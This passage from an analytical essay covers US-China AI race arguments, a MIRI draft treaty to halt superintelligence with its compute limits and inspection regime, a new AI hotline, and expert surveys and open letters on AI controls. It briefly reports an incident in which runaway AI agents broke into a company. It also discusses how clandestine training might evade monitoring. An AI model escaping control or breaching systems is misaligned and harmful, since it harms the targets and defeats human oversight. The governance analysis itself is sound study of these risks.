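Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He argues that a small advantage in model quality does not automatically become military dominance, since manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. If AI became powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

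The most difficult question for supporters of a race is whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. If nobody can, it makes little difference to everyone else which country built it. If control is possible but takes time to develop, a lead is valuable mainly because it lets the leader slow down to work on safety without being overtaken.

### Is pacing at home enough?

Amodei would slow development at home, maintain controls on chip exports and negotiate with China on safety. Amodei believes this can make the risks "very small" without a pause. Because the November essay rarely mentions international coordination, Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

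Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree because they think getting risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so they want a pause followed by negotiations. They think a pause would show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, they would also look for ways to slow China down.

Amodei faces a similar problem. He wanted an extra year or two "without sacrificing" the American lead, but a one-year delay would more than use up a six-month lead. His plan works only if export controls lengthen the lead or China slows down too, so the talks, the third part of his plan, matter more than the space he gives them suggests.

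### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Lifland cites a proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one example of a deal worth pursuing. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their paper includes a full draft treaty.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would manage the details. The agreement would sort training by the total computation it uses:

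| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on training computation is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Companies could keep running the models they already have. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation.

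That second reason is also why they would restrict research. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four more years of such progress, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need only:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that in nine days. A limit on training alone would therefore become almost impossible to enforce. The draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on more efficient AI chips. It allows research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

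#### How inspectors would check

The parties would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility or start monitoring it where it is. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of electricity use would then show whether anyone was training a new model. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to check the results. They could limit the speed of connections between chips, because training currently requires much faster connections than running a finished model does.

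Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. This is more practical than it sounds because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan's status is a diplomatic problem, but the authors point out that it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

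To find secret projects, governments would rely on their intelligence services, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum. Governments could also request an inspection of a suspicious site and would get access within 24 hours.

#### Countries outside the agreement

Members would not normally sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that refused to join the agreement. Those countries might still be able to rent monitored computing power in member countries. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. The other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

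A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later resumed dangerous work. These terms are far harsher than those of most arms treaties because they rest on the belief that a single violation could kill everyone. They give weaker countries a strong incentive to join. The threat of attack is less convincing against the United States or China, since neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war.

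### Could the parties detect cheating?

Amodei wants any talks to take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance, which is considerable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with 10,000 H100s because of their size and electricity use. They are unsure about centers with 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. But they argue that small clusters are too slow to matter, since sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

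That reply depends on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the limit on chips. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers and that only hundreds are critical, so governments could track many of them. They concede that a few people working on a completely different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

Inspections also let foreign officials see inside sensitive sites. The draft would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at military facilities, and would forbid inspectors to take data away. Chips that could securely report their own use would help, but the authors expect these to need another two to five years of development. Until then, the parties would have to keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

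The draft requires the whole Executive Council to agree to an inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Both countries would also gather their own intelligence, and a veto would look suspicious, but the inspections are supposed to settle suspicions. Better technology would not fix this weakness, but negotiators could remove it by letting either country demand a limited number of inspections that the other could not refuse.

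The paper defends the general approach by citing precedents. Verification of START I, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. The paper acknowledges that these precedents show such a system is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

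Their case is also weaker now than it was in 2025. They judged then that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at that time, partly because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. They warned that if models gained that ability, inspectors would have to monitor how people used finished models, which is harder than detecting new training. Amodei says such a speedup has been happening since the summer of 2026, so an agreement negotiated now would need much closer monitoring of existing models than the draft describes.

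### The September hotline

The authors did not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once, and their list of immediate steps included AI hotlines between the United States and China. Ten months later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries will speed up work on military crisis communications.

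ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The channel could help in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face. If runaway American agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. Amodei welcomed the channel, but a hotline does not slow anyone's development or let either side check what the other is training. Scher and colleagues' staged plan pairs secure channels with annual confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs, neither of which the September announcements promised.

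## How far do experts agree?

Most experts who have answered surveys want developers to test powerful models and let outsiders check the results, but there is much less evidence that they support rules that would block a model.

### What safety specialists wanted in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The researchers defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They contacted 92 specialists between April 26 and May 8, 2023, and 51 (55 percent) replied, about half of them from AI companies. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the statements closest to the controls now under debate.

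| What a company should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of its models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Avoid unsafe open-sourcing | 1.3 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal use of a model much like a release | 1.0 |
| Notify a government body before release | 0.9 |
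| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |

Ninety-eight percent agreed with the first two statements, and even the last had more supporters than opponents. But the statements described what companies should do, and a person could want OpenAI to hire auditors while opposing a law that forces it to. The wording was also abstract, which Schuett and colleagues suspect raised agreement. People who support a pause after a dangerous result could still disagree about which results are dangerous enough to justify one.

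Statements that involved the government scored lower. On notifying a government body before release, company staff averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 13 academics. Across all 50 statements, company staff were more supportive than academics.

### Stopping a model, if the regulator is competent

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about strict controls. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would reduce it. Between 51 and 78 percent said the same of immediately halting a model's development or release when the model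 crosses a risk threshold set by a third party.

Most respondents therefore thought a halt would be effective, but the questions assumed that it would be legally required and well executed, and that regulators would be competent. The dispute over Fable was largely about whether the US government was a competent regulator. Only 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry, and three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls.

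Other experts doubt that competent regulators will exist. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5 percent of foreign policy experts expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. Regulatory capture was among their main worries. These were different people answering different questions, but an expert could consistently believe that a power to halt models would work if a capable regulator held it and still not want to give it to any existing agency.

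For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The group was divided over "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed, but almost all favored some form of transparency.

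The researchers gave three main objections to red lines. The first was that a precise limit, such as a benchmark score, becomes a worse measure of the danger over time, while a vague one is hard to enforce. The second was that verification would be difficult, and some thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. The third was that a limit set too early could block harmless progress, while one set too late would be useless. One former employee of a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair summary of the case for a crude rule such as a compute cap.

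### Do AI researchers want to slow down?

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had a broader sample. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 replies. The reported 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the analyzed replies came from about 4.3 percent of those emailed.

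Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of respondents disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. Some of those who disagreed may have been happy with the current speed rather than wanting a slowdown. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, researchers were asked more directly which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current one and 39 percent a faster one. Only 5 percent chose a much slower rate.

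Most of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The survey did not define the term, and "advanced" in mid-2024 meant models far weaker than those that can now attack corporate networks. Even so, the result weakens the claim that the profession would support a ban on publishing weights. The 2023 specialists leaned against open release, but their statement covered only *unsafe* releases.

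None of these results measures support for licensing, a 60-day waiting period, a cap on research computation or a ban on superintelligence. A claim that most AI experts favor any of these policies would need other evidence.

### How worried are they?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody added new safeguards. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10 percent even with "pragmatic mitigations". The experts considered developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, but they were not asked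 which rules to adopt.

By contrast, when O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the surveys' questions. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, far short of human extinction, and a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Neither result measures how many experts want strict controls.

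O'Donovan and colleagues reused some questions from earlier British polls and found that 9 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the UK public. The surveys were a year apart and the researchers came from many countries, so the exact gap is uncertain. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that both experts and the American public wanted more regulation. This is evidence against the claim that only uninformed people want rules, but "more regulation" could mean anything from a disclosure form to a license.

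### Three open letters

The best-known calls for strict controls are open letters. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, but no leading company paused its training.

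*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that critics accused the letter's prominent signatories of trying to hold back their competitors for financial gain, or of ignoring the harm AI was already doing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. Counting the people who didn't sign would therefore group him with people who saw no danger at all.

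The institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The last two signatures are evidence of how widely the concern has spread, but not of expert opinion. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Dean Ball dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy.

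The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked for much less. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter sought only the tools for pacing AI development and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. News coverage blurred this distinction. For example, ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down.

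The modest request attracted signers whom the earlier letters had not. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Ball wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. Other signers at OpenAI disagreed about what should come next. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another employee was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight a permanent pause.

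Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He objected that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures to one reader and human extinction to another. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and correct, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. Other critics thought the letter was motivated by profit or was a step toward international tyranny.

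### What signatures can't measure

The signatures on a letter don't show how many people disagree with it. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, 1,095 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed on the first evening, about 4 percent of the roughly 26,000 people who listed those companies as their employer on LinkedIn. The share was 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google. The other 96 percent may have disagreed, been indifferent or never seen the letter.

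O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed replies from a similarly small share of the people they contacted. Their survey is still better evidence of opinion, because the researchers also counted people who disagreed. But the people who replied may differ from those who did not.

The seniority of some signers of the employees' letter is stronger evidence than the number of signers. When the people in charge of research at competing companies all say that AI development could outrun their ability to control it, it is hard to dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, however, so their employees did not have to defy them to sign it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Some employees were still cautious. In a copy of the list made by akrolsmir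 (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous.

The companies' names on the July letter about open weights and the unusual coalition behind November's statement on Anthropic show only that certain people or companies accepted a particular text. Neither document offered a way to record disagreement.

### Why experts disagree

Field and colleagues found a clear divide between researchers at frontier companies and those at universities. Company researchers regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their leaders' encouragement, and mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more skeptical. One said that raising the subject could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

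Each group has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Company researchers say they have watched one predicted obstacle after another disappear. Skeptics answer that believers choose to work at these companies, whose investors reward exaggeration. These explanations can both be true, so settling the factual question requires looking at what the models can do. Developments since the interviews favor the company researchers, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

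The divide may be specific to frontier companies. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3 percent who worried most about existential risk were about equally common in universities and in industry as a whole.

Experts' views also seem to vary with how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study it, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

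The choice of sample therefore matters a great deal. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and concede that they probably favored specialists they already knew. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 interviewees through personal and professional networks. O'Donovan and colleagues reached far beyond the safety community, but 77 percent of their respondents worked in universities or research organizations, 81 percent were men, and only 8 percent of those who named a country worked in China. The evidence about controls that would need China's cooperation thus includes few researchers who work there.

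People can also decline to take a survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 Expert Survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If other skeptics did the same, the survey overstated the profession's concern.

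The surveys about specific controls may also no longer reflect what experts think, because researchers collected all the responses before Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 and before the government forced Fable off the market. The first event might have persuaded some experts that governments need the power to block models, while the second might have persuaded others that governments can't be trusted with it. A new survey would have to address both concerns by specifying which agency could stop a model, what evidence it would need, and whether the developer could appeal.
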